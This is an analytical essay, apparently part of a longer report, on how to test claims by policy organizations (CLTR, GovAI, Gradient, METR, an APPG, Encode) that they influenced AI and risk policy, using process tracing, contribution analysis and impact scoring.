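Both sides may also have drawn on a shared source. In 2022, *The UK Defence AI Strategy*, by Whittlestone, Cooke and colleagues, urged Britain's Ministry of Defence to consider the "three lines" model of risk management, in which some staff manage a risk, others oversee them, and a third group checks the work independently. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank on extreme risks, was one of the organizations behind that advice. According to CLTR's *Our Work*, it briefed the Labour Party on a similar structure in 2024. But Whittlestone and colleagues describe the model as best practice in the private sector,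 so a ministry that adopted it could have got the idea elsewhere, for example from a large accounting firm.

Coincidental matches also become more likely as an organization makes more recommendations. Suppose the imaginary Larch Institute publishes 40 recommendations, and each has a 15% chance of resembling something in the next national strategy even if no official reads it. Larch can then expect six matches without any influence. A list of matches is hard to interpret unless the organization also lists the recommendations that matched nothing. Whittlestone and colleagues come fairly close to doing this by listing four groups of commitments that reflect their recommendations, followed by six questions the ministry still had to answer.

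### What each kind of evidence can show

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | Somebody involved in the document knew the work and found it useful. | Whether the work changed anything |
| Shared wording | The two texts have a common origin, if the wording is unusual. | Who borrowed from whom, and whether both borrowed from someone else |
| Timing | The advice came early enough to matter. | What else happened before the decision |
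| Thank-you letter | Officials received the advice and were at least polite about it. | Whether they acted on it |
| Seat in the drafting | The person had a chance to change the text. | Which passages they changed, and what a substitute would have written |
| Official's testimony | Someone who was there remembers the advice as important. | Whether colleagues remember it the same way |

A citation is stronger evidence if the cited organization had no part in the document. The *2025 Impact Report* of Gradient Institute, an Australian nonprofit, notes that the International AI Safety Report of February 2026, a worldwide review of the science, cites the institute's study of the risks of AI agents working together. Gradient's staff reviewed several full drafts of the safety report, so the citation isn't fully independent, though they may have had nothing to do with it. A research center at the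 University of California, Berkeley, also cited the study extensively, and Gradient doesn't mention any involvement in that work.

Timing can help show which parts of a policy an organization could have influenced. In 2025, after America's AI Action Plan told the US Department of Labor to better measure AI's effects on jobs, GovAI researchers studied how the department could do so. If the department adopts a method that GovAI proposed, GovAI may have influenced how it measures those effects, but not the decision to improve the measurements.

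GovAI and Gradient both helped draft the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. GovAI's Markus Anderljung was a vice-chair, while Gradient's staff joined the working groups on risk assessment and technical risk mitigation. Both organizations can truthfully say that they contributed, but a vice-chair has far more control over the text than a member of a working group.

Even a vice-chair's influence is hard to measure from outside. A vice-chair has to reconcile other people's views, so a passage that resembles GovAI's research may have come from someone else. If Anderljung had declined the role, another expert would presumably have taken it, and GovAI doesn't identify any passage that would have been different without him. It says only that its researchers "provided research and expertise" as the EU began implementing its AI Act, and that some of them gave expert opinions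 on the act's scope through the European Commission's research service. These statements are modest and probably true, but they describe the researchers' work rather than its effect on policy.

Testimony from officials is useful only if it covers the organization's role. Gradient's account of Australia's Guidance for AI Adoption quotes an assistant minister, Andrew Charlton, describing the guidance as a call to arms for businesses, but the quotation doesn't mention Gradient. An official could help much more by describing what an early draft contained, what changed after the organization commented, and who else had asked for the same change. Former officials may speak more freely, though they will also have forgotten more.

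### Other explanations for a match

The government may already have planned to do what the organization recommended. According to Gradient, Australia's National AI Centre, a government body, saw that businesses lacked practical guidance and engaged Gradient in July 2025 to help write some. The government released the guidance in October. It therefore seems to have decided to produce guidance before Gradient began working on it.

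Gradient has much better evidence of influence on the content. It developed the six recommended practices and the templates for businesses jointly with the centre. Some of the templates are based on ones Gradient had already made for nonprofits with a grant from Google's philanthropic arm, so anyone with both versions could compare them. Gradient's statement that it "shaped the standard" seems fair. But the centre could probably have hired another contractor, whose guidance might have been much the same.

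Several groups may also have given the same advice. *The UK Defence AI Strategy* had seven authors: one from CLTR, one from GovAI, and five from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. It says that several of the ministry's commitments "reflect our recommendations". Founders Pledge's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience*, a page recommending CLTR to donors, describes the same result as "many of CLTR's recommendations adopted". The page links to the joint article but doesn't mention the other two organizations when describing this success. A donor who read a similar page about each of the three organizations could count the same strategy three times.

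The wording has also become stronger. "Reflect" describes a resemblance, while "adopted" suggests that the ministry took the ideas from CLTR. Founders Pledge was making a case for giving CLTR more money, though it had no obvious reason of its own to exaggerate.

Finally, officials may cite research to support a decision they have already made. The sociologist Carol Weiss described this in 1979 as using research for political ammunition. The document looks the same whether a study persuaded the officials or they found it afterward. To tell the difference, an investigator has to know when the officials first read it and what they were planning at the time. Even if they found it afterward, a good study may help them defend the policy against a skeptical finance ministry. In that case the organization helped the policy survive but didn't originate it.

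### Process tracing

*Process tracing* is a way of testing a causal claim about a single case. The investigator works out what evidence each explanation would have left behind, then looks for it. How much a piece of evidence matters depends on its *likelihood ratio*, which compares how probable the evidence is if the claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false:

$$LR=\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not }H)}$$

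*H* is the claim and *E* is the evidence. The updated odds of the claim are its original odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. A claim with a 30% chance of being true has odds of 30 to 70, or 0.43. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 raises the odds to 0.86, which is a probability of 46%. Evidence with a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, even if it looks impressive in an annual report.

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera distinguished four tests:

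- **Straw in the wind.** The evidence is a little more likely if the claim is true. Finding it or failing to find it changes the odds only slightly.
- **Hoop.** The evidence is almost certain to exist if the claim is true, but it could easily exist anyway. A claim that fails this test is probably false, while one that passes is still in the running.
- **Smoking gun.** The evidence would be very surprising if the claim were false, but it may not exist even if the claim is true. Finding it is powerful support, and failing to find it does little damage.
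- **Doubly decisive.** The evidence is almost certain if the claim is true and very unlikely if it is false, so the test more or less settles the question either way.

In the Defence AI Strategy, the ministry promised to consider "extreme and even existential risks" from AI. This wording is fairly distinctive, and one of the three organizations has "existential risk" in its name. The strategy's commitment to promote "safe, responsible and ethical use" of AI would be much weaker evidence of influence, because almost any ministry might write that unprompted.

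The claim here is that advice from the seven authors led the ministry to mention existential risks, and the alternative is that the mention came from somewhere else. The probabilities in this table are invented for illustration.

| Test | Evidence | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Ratio if found | Ratio if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The authors publicly say the commitment reflects their advice | 80% | 60% | 1.3 | 0.5 |
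| Hoop | The authors advised the ministry before it finished the strategy | 100% | 50% | 2 | 0 |
| Smoking gun | An official's email accepts their suggestion to mention existential risks | 30% | 2% | 15 | 0.71 |
| Doubly decisive | Dated drafts show the mention appearing just after they suggested it | 95% | 5% | 19 | 0.05 |

For the first two tests, the evidence comes from the authors' article, where they say that the commitment reflects their recommendations and that they gave feedback on parts of earlier drafts. Together these statements multiply the odds by about 2.7. A reader who began at 30% should move to about 53%, one who began at 10% to 23%, and one who began at 50% to 73%. The published evidence makes the claim more plausible, but a skeptic and a supporter would still be far from agreeing.

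The other two tests need documents that the authors didn't publish with their article. A reader who now puts the probability at 53% would raise it to about 94% if the email were found, and lower it to 45% if someone searched the ministry's files properly and didn't find it. Until someone searches, the probability should stay at 53%, because not having the email is evidence only if someone has looked for it.

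Comparing the drafts would be better still. It would raise the reader's estimate from 53% to 96% if the mention appeared after the authors' suggestion, or lower it to 6% if it didn't. The ratios for the email and the drafts shouldn't simply be multiplied, because anyone who had found the email would already expect the drafts to match.

The numbers are guesses, but they show where people disagree. A skeptic might argue that several other groups were urging the ministry to mention existential risks at the same time, so the mention could easily have appeared just after the authors suggested it even if another group was responsible. If the chance of that is 40% instead of 5%, the ratio for the drafts falls from 19 to 2.4, and the test is no longer decisive. The investigator would then also need to see the other groups' submissions.

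Process tracing also shows only how the idea reached the document. It could prove that advice from Whittlestone and colleagues led the ministry to mention existential risks, but another group might have persuaded the ministry if they had stayed silent. The mention is only a sentence in a strategy, and Whittlestone and colleagues themselves found it unclear how the ministry would ensure that anyone recognized extreme risks in practice.

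### Contribution analysis

Some claims of influence concern years of work and can't be tied to one sentence. *Contribution analysis*, which the Canadian evaluator John Mayne developed, is often more useful for these. It asks whether an organization was plausibly one of the causes of an outcome, and doesn't try to calculate its share. In outline, it works like this:

1. Describe the chain of events by which the organization's work was supposed to produce the outcome.
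2. List the assumptions behind each link in the chain, and the other things that could have produced the outcome.
3. Gather evidence on each link and each alternative.
4. Write an account of what probably happened, including the weak links.
5. Look for more evidence where the account is weak, and revise it.

Gradient's claim about Australia's AI Safety Institute suits this method. The government announced the institute in November 2025, with $30 million over four years. Gradient says it had been arguing for one since July 2023, through four formal submissions to government bodies, a paper written with the nonprofit Good Ancestors Policy, and a joint presentation to officials in Canberra. It says the institute's planned scope closely aligns with its proposals.

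The first link, from Gradient's work to officials hearing about it, is strong. The department that heard the presentation also paid Gradient for research on AI safety, so its officials evidently took Gradient seriously. The last link has some support if the scope matches. The middle is weak because Gradient offers no evidence that its arguments changed an official's mind, or that ministers heard about them before deciding.

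The government's decision has other good explanations. Britain announced its own institute in 2023, and other governments had set up similar bodies. Australian government agencies were already taking part in joint testing with an international network of these institutes, so the lack of an Australian one must have looked odd. Gradient acknowledges that many organizations contributed. It was probably one of several groups that helped make the institute a respectable option, but the evidence doesn't show that the government would have decided differently, or later, without Gradient.

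Process tracing is better when a claim concerns a particular passage or decision and the documents exist. Contribution analysis is better for a long campaign with many participants, especially if the organization wants to learn which parts of its work seem useful. The main weakness of contribution analysis is that a plausible account is easy to write. If every group that sent in a submission could write an equally convincing account, the analysis shows only that they all took part.

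### Companies that adopt an outside group's idea

AI companies also take up ideas from outside groups. A *frontier safety policy* is a company's published plan for testing its most capable models for severe risks and deciding what protections they need. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and was formerly called ARC Evals, compared the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). In a later edition, METR says that it introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, that the first one followed that September, and that twelve companies now have one.

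Anthropic wrote that first policy, and its account supports METR's. The original *Responsible Scaling Policy* describes its commitments as "in the spirit of" both emerging government policy and a framework that ARC Evals and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano were developing. When Anthropic announced the policy, it thanked ARC Evals for its expertise and said the group's framework had inspired its own approach.

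Anthropic's acknowledgment of ARC Evals is unusually good evidence of where the idea came from, because Anthropic made it in writing, at the time, and gave up some credit for originality by doing so. Anthropic did have a reason to be generous, since association with an outside evaluator made its policy look more credible, but it would be strange to make up such a specific influence. Someone comparing only publication dates could have missed the connection, because ARC Evals was still developing its framework when Anthropic published its policy.

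The case for METR's influence on the other companies is weaker. The first three policies may be similar because all three companies drew on METR's work, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind could also have borrowed from Anthropic. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies agreed to evaluate their models for severe risks and put the necessary protections in place. Only three of them had already published detailed policies, so pressure from governments is an obvious explanation for many of the later policies.

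METR could reply that the governments' request was based on its idea. That is plausible, and it would mean METR had a large indirect influence. But the idea would then have passed through Anthropic and several governments, each of which had other reasons to want such policies. Even if METR introduced the concept first, every later company may have adopted it for someone else's reasons.

GovAI also claims a role in leading AI companies' voluntary frameworks. Its *Annual Report 2024* says the companies drew on its research and expertise, and in 2025 GovAI gave feedback on such frameworks. Both organizations' claims could be true, since METR could have supplied the concept and GovAI some of the details. However, neither GovAI report names a provision that a company changed on GovAI's advice.

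An idea can also change after a company adopts it. METR's *Published company policies* lists at least nine versions of Anthropic's policy, four of them dated between February and May 2026. Anthropic's acknowledgment of ARC Evals comes from the first version. METR may well have influenced the later ones, since it publishes sample policies and offers to advise companies, but showing this would require separate evidence.

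### Private advice and the limits of measurement

Much of the advice organizations give never becomes public. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience says much of its work consists of workshops, briefings and reports for the British government. In spring 2024 it sent the Cabinet Office six commentaries on draft assessments of long-term risks. It also wrote a brief for the technology department on how frontier AI developers should manage risk, and was advising teams across that department on regulation.

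CLTR states an intention for the brief, which "aims to inform" future regulation and the companies' own practices. The government elected in 2024 promised to regulate the development of frontier AI but had not done so by early 2025, so there was not yet a law to compare the brief with. CLTR's advice may still have improved an unpublished draft or persuaded officials to drop a bad proposal, but the public record would not show either.

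Some meetings are held under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. GovAI held a closed reception on company safety frameworks under this rule in Paris in February 2025, and that September it co-hosted a roundtable under the same rule with 10 to 15 experts on Britain's position in AI. The rule helps people speak freely, but it also means that an official who picks up an idea at the roundtable can't credit the person who suggested it.

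Public claims are a biased sample of influence because they favor organizations that publish their recommendations over those that advise privately. California's public register lists the sponsors of bills, but no such register lists everyone who suggested wording for a government strategy. An influential private adviser may therefore have less to show donors than an organization that publishes a lot but has little influence. Private advice is also hard to check, so advisers who achieved nothing can hint that they achieved a lot.

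Researchers who study think tanks have had trouble measuring influence too. The political scientist Donald Abelson warned in *Do Think Tanks Matter?* that media mentions and appearances before legislators measure a think tank's visibility rather than its influence. Weiss found that research often works slowly, by changing how officials think about a problem, and that they may not remember where the ideas came from. An organization can have its largest effect this way without any document that shows it.

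The British government's guidance on evaluating its policies, *Quality in policy impact evaluation (QPIE)*, lists conditions that make effects hard to measure, including a distant relationship between cause and outcome, a small or gradual effect, and a launch across the whole country at once. Advice on a national AI strategy has most of these problems, although the guidance isn't about think tanks. *QPIE* also warns that a before-and-after comparison needs a strong reason to rule out other influences, "not simply a lack of obvious alternative explanations". A think tank that says it knows of no other source for an idea hasn't met that standard.

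Researchers can measure the influence of ideas well when many governments face the same choice. In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Jonas Hjort and three other economists described an experiment they ran with officials from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. Telling randomly chosen mayors about research on reminder letters to taxpayers made their towns 10 percentage points more likely to send the letters. So research can change policy, at least when a mayor can adopt a cheap, simple policy without much opposition.

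An AI policy group could try something similar with American states by choosing at random which 25 legislatures to brief first. With 25 states in each group, it would probably miss any effect smaller than about 35 to 40 percentage points. It would also have to stop the briefed states from sharing the briefing with the others, which seems unlikely to work for long. A similar test of national strategies would have even fewer cases.

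The most practical way to improve the evidence about private advice would be to keep better records. Before the government publishes anything, an organization could give its funder a dated copy of every recommendation, including any it might later want to leave out. An independent evaluator could then interview officials in confidence and publish only a conclusion about how much the advice had mattered. Some officials would refuse, and others would overstate the advice's influence out of politeness, but the evaluator could ask which other groups had made the same recommendation and what was in the draft before the advice arrived.

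## Scoring policy influence in percentages

Some organizations put a number on their own influence. A small group in the British Parliament did this for two policy changes in 2021, and one of its former staff scored both again in 2025.

An all-party parliamentary group brings together members of both houses of Parliament to discuss a subject. It has no formal powers or funding, so charities or companies often pay for its staff, called the *secretariat*. Cambridge students set up the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations in 2017, and from 2019 a paid secretariat worked on long-term policymaking and catastrophic risks. According to the EA Forum's *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations*, by June 2022 the group had received more than $250,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and more than $60,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, which runs the Long-Term Future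 Fund.

### Three scores for each policy change

*APPG for Future Generations Impact report* (Brian and Hilton, 2021) covers the 13 months to June 2021 and gives each policy change three scores. Brian and Hilton both worked for the secretariat. Sam Hilton, posting as weeatquince, later defined the scores in *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective* (2025).

The *impact level* is low, medium or high, depending on how far the change moves the organization toward its long-term policy goals. The *attribution percentage* is the organization's share of the meaningful work that outside groups did to bring about the change. These shares add up to 100%, as Shapley values do, but they measure how much work each group did rather than what the work changed. The *counterfactual percentage* is the chance that the change would not have happened without the organization.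 Unlike attribution percentages, these can add up to far more than 100%. A group that only made one phone call to the right minister might have an attribution percentage of 2% and a counterfactual percentage of 90%.

| Policy change | Impact level | Attribution | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| A future generations policy in Scotland | Medium | 95% | 95% |
| A UK government commitment to review its approach to risk assessment | High | 85% | 67% |

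### The Scottish promise

Philippa Whitford, a vice-chair of the group, sat in the UK Parliament for the Scottish National Party (SNP), which governed Scotland. She wanted a Scottish version of a bill on future generations that the group was promoting in London. The secretariat introduced her to the Welsh commissioner for future generations and helped draft a resolution, which the SNP's conference passed in November 2020. In its manifesto for the 2021 election, the SNP promised a Wellbeing and Sustainable Development Bill that would make public bodies consider the long-term consequences of their decisions.

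Brian and Hilton believed that the group, and Whitford especially, had driven this change. They knew of other charities campaigning on sustainable development, but none that spoke for future generations. They thought there was minimal chance that the promise would have been made without the group.

Both scores look too high. A month before the conference, Scotland's International Development Alliance, an association of more than 200 organizations, had asked every party for nearly the same thing. *Scotland for a Fairer World* (2020), the Alliance's proposal, calls for a bill with the same title the SNP later used. The bill would have required public bodies to consider the short- and long-term impact of their decisions and created an independent commissioner. The Alliance had consulted its members that summer, while the secretariat approached Scottish charities only after the conference, so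 the proposal can't have come from those meetings.

Scotland's International Development Alliance also claims credit for the promise, which its *Wellbeing & sustainable development* attributes to the Alliance "and other organisations". The head of Oxfam Scotland gave a similar account in March 2022, recorded in minutes published as the Scottish Parliament CPG on International Development's *Towards a Wellbeing and Sustainable Development Bill*. He recalled that the Alliance and many of its members had pressed all the parties to promise the bill, and that many had done so. Whitford's resolution can hardly explain why parties other than her own agreed.

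Both campaigns probably mattered. A resolution from the SNP's own conference must have influenced the people writing its manifesto, and Brian and Hilton themselves thought other charities were largely responsible for the bill's title. But an attribution of 95% leaves only 5% for everyone else. The counterfactual score is even harder to defend, because the Alliance might well have secured the promise alone.

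The scores also count Whitford's own work as the group's. That is reasonable, since she was an officer of the parliamentary group, but donors were paying for the secretariat, and she might have proposed a resolution without its help.

### A success that came too easily

Hilton and a colleague, Caroline Baylon, wrote a paper on what Britain's risk planners could learn from COVID-19. In November 2020 Cabinet Office staff emailed the secretariat to say they would review the method behind the national risk assessment, the government's analysis of the most serious dangers facing the country. They had not made this commitment public. The secretariat launched the paper in Parliament in February 2021. In March the government published its Integrated Review of security and foreign policy, and Resilience First (2021) lists a review of the approach to risk assessment among its priority actions. The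 deputy national security adviser also wrote to thank Hilton for contributing to the Integrated Review.

Brian and Hilton based their 85% attribution on the email, the letter and the attendance at the launch. They acknowledged help from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) and knew of one other publication that had suggested such a review.

Before writing the paper, Brian and Hilton would have put the chance of the review happening anyway at less than 10%. Afterward they put it at about a third, because such an easy success suggested that they might have recommended something the government was already planning. Moving from 10% to a third implies that an easy success is about 4.5 times as likely if the review was coming anyway as it is if the review was not. Many organizations would have taken a quick success as proof of their influence. Brian and Hilton also advise other policy groups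 to seek changes that the government will make if pushed. This case shows the risk in that advice, since a change may be easy to win because the government was already planning it.

Even a third may be too low. The Cabinet Office commissioned the Royal Academy of Engineering to review the assessment's method in January 2021, though Brian and Hilton date this to June. January was before both the launch and the public commitment, so the launch can't have caused the review. The November email did come before the review was commissioned. It shows that officials were in touch with the secretariat, but not whether they got the idea from the paper or were describing a plan they already had. The pandemic had given them an obvious reason to make such a plan. Process tracing could help if officials released their internal emails from before November.

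### Results they did not claim

Brian and Hilton also listed developments that matched their goals but for which they claimed little or no credit. In September 2021 the United Nations proposed a special envoy for future generations, three months after the secretariat spoke to the UN about the subject. They called their role negligible and thought the UN would have done the same without them.

The National Resilience Strategy was a more tempting case to claim credit for. When the minister Penny Mordaunt launched its call for evidence, she used central themes from *Future Proof*, a report to which Hilton had contributed. The call also echoed ideas from the group's meetings and its risk paper. Brian and Hilton had no evidence that their work was the cause, so they described their role as "likely small but non-zero" and left the strategy out of their policy wins. This restraint suggests their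 scores were sincere, although the Scottish ones still seem wrong.

### What a policy win cost

Brian and Hilton estimated that the group achieved one major policy success for about every £35,000 it spent. They included a success from the previous 15 months, when the House of Lords agreed to set up a committee on risk assessment and risk management. The group spent about £38,000 in that period and £63,500 in the next, so its three successes cost £101,500 in total, or about £33,800 each.

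The committee counted as a full win in 2021, but the APPG for Future Generations had been more cautious in its first impact report, in 2020. There, the APPG called the committee a significant success, but said that the group had not yet changed any UK policy or law, and declined to estimate cost-effectiveness. It also cited research finding that the government implements about 40% of select committees' recommendations.

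The table uses only the £63,500 and the two wins from 2020–21.

| How to count the two wins | Number of wins | Cost per win |
|---|---|---|
| One each | 2 | £31,750 |
| Weighted by attribution | 0.95 + 0.85 = 1.80 | £35,300 |
| Weighted by counterfactual | 0.95 + 0.67 = 1.62 | £39,200 |
| Weighted by both | 0.90 + 0.57 = 1.47 | £43,100 |

The choice of weights makes little difference because all the scores are high, but changing the scores matters more. If each win had a 50% chance of happening anyway, an assumption that seems easier to defend, the counterfactual-weighted cost would be £63,500.

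Dividing the whole budget by the number of wins is fair, because it includes the cost of work that led nowhere. The risk paper took about an eighth of staff time, or roughly £8,000, and a group that wanted to look cost-effective could have advertised that figure. But the budget understates the cost, because the staff accepted low pay. The first report estimated that the 15 months it covered would have cost about £80,000 if the staff had earned what they could get elsewhere. Using that figure raises the average cost of the three wins to £47,800 each, even without a similar correction for the second period.

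Three wins are also too few to establish a rate. If wins come at random but at a steady average rate, three in 28 months are compatible with a long-run cost of anywhere from about £12,000 to £164,000 each. Brian and Hilton correctly warned that later years might look worse, since an unusually good result tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. Hilton's 2025 list has only one later key impact, a strategic foresight group created in Ukraine's parliament in May 2022, although the secretariat kept working until January 2024.

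### Whether using both scores discounts twice

Brian and Hilton published the two percentages side by side without multiplying them. Multiplying them can discount a group's credit twice for the same thing, even though it looks cautious. Suppose CLTR was also pressing for the risk review and had a 33% chance of securing it alone. CLTR's efforts would lower the group's attribution, because CLTR did part of the work, and also the group's counterfactual score, because CLTR might have succeeded without the group.

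The product is also an unsound way to divide credit. If the Larch Institute and the Alder Fund would each have been enough on its own to get a law passed, both counterfactual scores are zero, so both products are zero however the work was shared.

Hilton defines the counterfactual score by what would have happened without one organization's contribution. Multiplying it by the group's share of the work would make sense if the score instead described all the outside groups together. If there was a 67% chance that the government would not have acted without any of them, and one group did 85% of their work, that group could reasonably claim 57% of a win. Under Hilton's definition, a donor who wants to know what the group changed should use the counterfactual score alone, which gives £39,200. None of these figures accounts for the impact level, so a manifesto promise counts as much as a working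 reform.

### What had become of the wins by December 2025

In December 2025 Hilton reviewed what had happened since and gave new scores. He combined the Lords committee and the risk review into one entry.

| Policy change | Impact level | Attribution | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scottish plans for a future generations commissioner | Low (was medium) | 45% (was 95%) | 95% (unchanged) |
| UK risk review and Lords committee | Medium, with a question mark (review was high) | 50% (review was 85%) | 67% (unchanged) |

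The British changes had lasted fairly well. Judging by the public version of the risk assessment, Hilton thought the government now relied less on misleading "reasonable worst-case scenarios" and looked at some risks over five years instead of two. The group's paper had raised both points. But the public version still left out very unlikely disasters such as supervolcano eruptions, and it left out AI, though the government discusses AI in other documents. Hilton found little improvement in accountability for managing risks, and no public change to the rules on spending for long-term resilience.

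Other people helped make these improvements. In its response to the Lords committee, the UK Government said that several hundred people, including officials, academics and parliamentarians, had contributed to the review of the risk assessment. In June 2025, it also reported on changes to the assessment in its response to the COVID-19 public inquiry.

The Scottish promise achieved much less. The government said in September 2021 that it would bring forward a bill, but two years later it said only that it would "continue to explore" one. Cook (2025) recounts in *Wellbeing and Sustainable Development (Scotland) Bill* that the government held a consultation in December 2023, dropped its own bill in favor of one from Sarah Boyack, a Labour member, and then opposed Boyack's bill in September 2025. Hilton thought a commissioner somewhat unlikely. Five weeks after his review, the Scottish Parliament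 rejected Boyack's bill by 91 votes to 25. Pickering notes in *SNP vote down Boyack's Bill* that the SNP had promised such a bill in its manifesto.

The secretariat's share of the credit in Scotland therefore depends heavily on which outcome is counted. It is largest for the conference resolution, which the secretariat helped write but which bound nobody outside the party, smaller for the manifesto, and smallest for the bill that reached a vote. In their summary, Brian and Hilton claimed credit for the Scottish government's "plans for a Future Generations Commissioner", but the manifesto promise they quote doesn't mention a commissioner. They report that Patrick Harvie, one of two Green politicians who joined the government after the election, was in charge of those plans, so the Greens may deserve some of the credit.

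The same problem affects the new scores. Hilton cut the Scottish attribution to 45% because other organizations had kept up the pressure since 2021. But their later campaigning can't reduce the group's share of a promise the SNP had already made, so the 45% must cover both the promise and what followed. Scoring the promise and the later results separately would be clearer. Hilton also left the counterfactual score at 95%, although the Alliance's 2020 proposal is a good reason to lower it.

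Multiplying the new scores gives 0.76 wins. Since the British entry now includes the committee, the relevant spending is the full £101,500, and the cost per win rises to about £133,000. This figure still does not account for the lower impact levels.

### Checking again after five and ten years

Hilton thinks that impact reporting on policy is generally very poor, even among groups connected to effective altruism. He complains that some count meetings or newspaper mentions as impact, and others are extremely vague. He still likes the three scores, and proposes that policy organizations check what became of their wins after five and ten years. He also wants funders to demand better reports.

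The Scottish case shows why the proposal is a good one. In 2021 a reader could confirm that the SNP had made the promise but couldn't know whether the party would keep it. A review a year later would have found the government still saying it would legislate. Follow-ups can also improve a group's record. Hilton had worried that the group's achievements would fade without its continued work, but found that other organizations had carried some of them on.

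Follow-ups don't solve the problem of people scoring their own work. Hilton helped write the 2021 scores and then revised them himself. He was leaving the project by then and had less reason to score it generously, which may partly explain why he lowered the scores. The group was also lucky that he did the review at all. It had lost its only staff member in January 2024 and its registration two months later, and it didn't run events again until November 2025.

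When an organization makes a claim, a funder could agree with it on what would count as success, and pay an outsider to do the follow-up. For Scotland, the test could have been whether a commissioner with legal powers was in office by 2026.

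## Naming laws passed and bills defeated

Anyone can check that the Scottish Parliament rejected Boyack's bill, because legislatures publish their votes. They also publish amendments and hearings, and some list the groups that supported or opposed a bill. A group that claims credit for a law can therefore point to more public evidence than one that advised on a government strategy. But these records cover only some of the work outside groups do on a bill.

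### Six roles and the records they leave

| Role | What the group does | Official record |
|---|---|---|
| Formal sponsor | Brings a proposal to a legislator and works to get it passed | In California, official analyses of the bill name the group. In Congress and most states, "sponsor" means a legislator. |
| Drafter | Writes some of the text | Usually none |
| Adviser | Comments on drafts and answers lawmakers' questions | Usually none |
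| Witness | Testifies at a hearing | The hearing record, often with video or written testimony |
| Coalition organizer | Recruits other groups, writes joint letters and plans events | Sometimes the letter and its signers, but rarely the organizer's role |
| Public supporter | Endorses the bill | A list of supporters, if the legislature keeps one |

American lobbying laws require many groups to report which bills they lobbied on and roughly how much they spent, but these reports don't show whether the lobbying influenced anyone.

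The best-documented role isn't always the most important. A public supporter may have spent ten minutes filling in a form, while the person who wrote a key definition may not be named anywhere. Encode claims two results from this less visible kind of work. It calls a clause in the 2025 defense authorization law, under which only a human decision by the president can launch a nuclear weapon, "our provision". It also says it "secured" language directing DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to prioritize research on making AI reliable and understandable. Congress doesn't publish the names of outsiders who propose such wording, so to check these claims a reader would need a dated draft that Encode had sent to a congressional office, or testimony from someone who worked there.

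### State laws on AI safety

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. It also makes developers report serious safety incidents and protects employees who raise concerns. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis, names three groups as the bill's sources: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Encode's claim to have formally sponsored the bill is therefore true, but its list of wins doesn't mention the other two sponsors.

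The analysis also lists 45 other supporters, including AI safety groups, labor unions and the California Democratic Party, and eight opponents, all of them business groups. The bill passed the Senate 37 to 0 and the Assembly 45 to 7. The bigger obstacle was probably Governor Newsom, who in 2024 had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same legislator, Scott Wiener. After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, and SB 53 put several of their recommendations into law. The Secure AI Project told legislators that the experts' report "forms the foundation" for the bill. This gave the experts some of the credit, but it was also good tactics, since a governor would find it awkward to veto his own experts' advice.

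If Encode had not been involved, Wiener would probably still have had the report, the two other sponsors and a reason to try again. Sponsorship is therefore good evidence that Encode contributed to the law, but only weak evidence that the law depended on Encode. The groups that had campaigned for SB 1047 can also claim some credit, because its defeat led to the report.

Legislators weakened SB 53 before it passed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists changes they made to address opponents' concerns. They removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and dropped whistleblower protection for contractors. They also raised the annual revenue at which the full requirements apply from $100 million to $500 million. The bill's opponents can therefore claim an impact on SB 53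 too, and theirs is easier to demonstrate, because the audit requirement is in one public version of the bill and missing from a later one. A sponsor that says only that it "helped pass" the bill doesn't identify any clauses it added or saved, though it could use the same versions to show them.

Encode says it also helped pass New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The New York law gives frontier AI companies 72 hours to report critical safety incidents. The Illinois law, signed in 2026, requires outside audits of these companies' safety practices, a safeguard that California had dropped. Encode's list mentions its appearance at the Illinois signing but doesn't otherwise describe what it did for either law.

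A bill's supporters are more likely to have affected the outcome if the bill faced organized opposition, as the RAISE Act did. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reports that a software industry association urged New York lawmakers to withdraw the bill. Readers can also look for Encode in official records, since Illinois lets people file a witness slip for or against a bill and New York requires lobbyists to name the bills they work on. Encode could also quote a legislator on what would have been different without its involvement.

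### Two claims to the TAKE IT DOWN Act

ARI and Encode both say they helped pass the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and both can be right. ARI makes the stronger claim, that its advocacy "ensured" passage, but Encode could still have helped even if the bill would have passed without it. The claims would conflict only if each group said it had led the same coalition or done most of the work.

Abuse survivors, child-safety groups and Melania Trump also backed the bill. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* quotes ARI's Chris MacKenzie as saying that such laws take "multiple tries", which suggests the campaigns may have made the law pass sooner rather than decided whether it would ever pass. ARI's most distinctive contribution was probably organizing legal scholars to explain why the bill was constitutional. If a legislator who had worried about free speech cited the scholars' memo when voting for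 the bill, that would be much better evidence of influence than a count of phone calls.

### How the Senate dropped the ban on state AI laws

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a right-leaning think tank, proposed a moratorium on state AI laws in 2024. House Republicans put a ten-year version into the One Big Beautiful Bill, President Trump's budget package. The House passed the bill 215 to 214 in May 2025. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for it, said two weeks later that she hadn't known it contained the moratorium and would have voted no if she had.

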